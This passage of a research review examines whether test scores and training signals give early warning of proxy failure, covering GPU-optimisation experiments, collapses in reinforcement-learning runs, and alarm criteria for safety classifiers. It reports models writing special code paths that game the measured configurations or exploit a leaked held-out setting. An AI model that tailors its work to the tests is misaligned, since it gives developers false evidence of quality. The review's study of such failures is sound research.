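A test that developers reserve for the end can lose its value even when nobody tries to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write GPU programs. In each round, a model proposed a revised program, and the system kept it if it ran faster on a set of measured configurations. After the last round, Gallego ran the final program once on a configuration not used in the selection.

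Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain on the new configuration. Ten of the 16 ran slower on it than the original program from which the search started, and two gave wrong results. One program, for which Opus 4.7 had written a special fast path for the measured setting, ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 0.90 times as fast on the new one.

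The 30% figure combines failures with different causes. Gallego attributes 11 of the 16 failures to programs that treated the measured configurations differently from others, and three to strategies that suited only the measured data. The remaining two were harmless because the hardware had no speed left to gain.

Three other task descriptions included the held-out configuration by mistake. Four programs contained code written specially for it and passed the final test. When Gallego removed that information and repeated the tasks, the special code disappeared in all four cases. The 30% therefore understates how often programs were tailored to the tests.

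Gallego also traced three runs after the fact. The measured and held-out scores moved together until a shortcut entered the program, after which the measured score kept rising and the held-out score fell. Regular held-out tests would have caught the problem in these runs when it arose, though not beforehand. But repeated testing on the same cases can inflate the score. In Gallego's theoretical model, when a pool of N test cases is used to decide k comparisons, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/N). Using the same pool for 100 comparisons instead of four could make the inflation five times as large.

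Much the same could happen to a paraphrase set. If a company ships whichever guard loses the least recall on the set, the set becomes part of what the company optimises for, and a small loss will gradually become weaker evidence that the guard handles rewording well. Writing new paraphrases for each release would avoid this, like the single-use tests that Yang and colleagues recommend.

### Fifteen steps before the reward fell

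*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training an agent to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. In four failed runs, the number of turns per question became erratic and spiked about fifteen training steps before the reward collapsed. Verma treats this as a warning and recommends saving a copy of the model and intervening when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level.

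There is little evidence for this. One of the four runs was unstable or crashed, another ran out of memory at around step 213, and a third showed "zero learning", so it had little reward to lose. Verma calls the multiplier a rule of thumb. The chapter doesn't report a false alarm rate or how often the number of turns spikes in healthy runs. Even if all four runs gave a clear warning, a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would be 40% to 100%.

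*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another collapsed run, in which a coding agent's turns per attempt averaged 18.9 over the first five steps. They fell from 9.0 to 1.0 between steps 17 and 25, while the reward dropped to a tenth of its value. A rule that flags only a rise in turns would have missed this, but one that flags any large change might have caught it, since the number had already halved by step 17. Another signal, the agreement between two parts of the training system, crossed its proposed alarm level at step 21, eight steps before someone stopped the run but after the collapse had begun.

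The more basic problem is that the reward is itself the proxy, and when a proxy leaves its target, the reward usually keeps rising while the real result gets worse. Verma's book mentions a case in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so nobody could have timed a warning against a fall in the reward. The number of turns may well help engineers rescue a failing training run, but these results don't connect it with whether the reward is still valid.

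### What an early warning must show

To test an alarm, researchers first need an event that they can date without using the alarm. For a safety classifier, this could be the first month in which recall on a fresh, randomly chosen set of labelled requests falls below 85% at a fixed false positive rate. They also have to choose the alarm's threshold before looking at the later data. Four quantities then matter:

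- Lead time is the time between the alarm and the event. It has to be longer than the operator needs to collect labels and retrain.
- The hit rate is the share of events that an alarm precedes within a stated period, such as three months.
- The false alarm rate is the share of comparable periods without an event in which the alarm goes off.
- The gain over auditing is what the alarm adds when the operator could spend the same money on labels.

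Suppose researchers follow 20 classifiers for a year. Eight lose recall, and the alarm goes off in time for six of them. It also goes off for three of the other 12. The hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 25%, but with so few classifiers, the 95% confidence intervals run from 35% to 97% and from 5% to 57%, respectively. This study could not distinguish a good alarm from a nearly useless one.

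Auditing is the hardest alternative for an alarm to beat. At one minute per request, an audit of 10,000 unflagged requests takes about 170 hours, so monthly audits take about 2,000 hours a year. Three audits a year would take about 500 hours, whether an alarm triggered them or they ran on fixed dates. Audits on fixed dates would find any lasting loss within about four months if they were precise enough, so an alarm is worth having only if it finds losses sooner or while they are still small. A paraphrase test could plausibly do so because it uses requests already known to be harmful, and reviewers need to read only those whose verdict changed.

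The table sets the main studies against these criteria. Leong's tests of shift detectors are included because they used safety classifiers.

| Study | Timing | Hit rate | False alarms | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues, 2025 detectors | Latency, counted from the start of hacking | 81.7% | 78.4% precision | No |
| Amudala | None | None | None | No |
| Gallego | The scores diverge when the shortcut appears (three runs) | None | None | No |
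| Verma | About 15 steps before the reward falls | Four failed runs, no rate | None | No |
| Leong | 39.7 prompts after the inputs change, with a window of 100 | 86.8% | 2.0–9.5% | Yes |

None of these studies measures all four quantities, and none shows that a safety classifier loses recall on reworded inputs before it fails more widely. Leong's tests come closest in method, but their alarms followed an abrupt change in the traffic rather than preceding a loss of recall.

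A study of a different question has a more suitable design, because it checked its indicator against a later outcome in every model, including those that did well. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) looked for a way to predict how much a language model gains from reinforcement learning with correct answers. The researchers trained seven models with a proxy reward based on the majority vote among each model's own answers, and noted the step at which the accuracy of that reward fell below 1%. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more when trained with correct answers. With only seven models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

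The same approach would work for safety classifiers. Researchers could train several dozen on the first month of the dated jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected, and measure how much recall each one loses on rewordings at that point. They could then check whether the classifiers that lost the most recall also missed the most jailbreaks nine months later, and whether a small labelled audit in the second month would have predicted those misses just as well. Because the jailbreaks in that dataset reuse the same few exploits, a convincing result would need a second dated collection.
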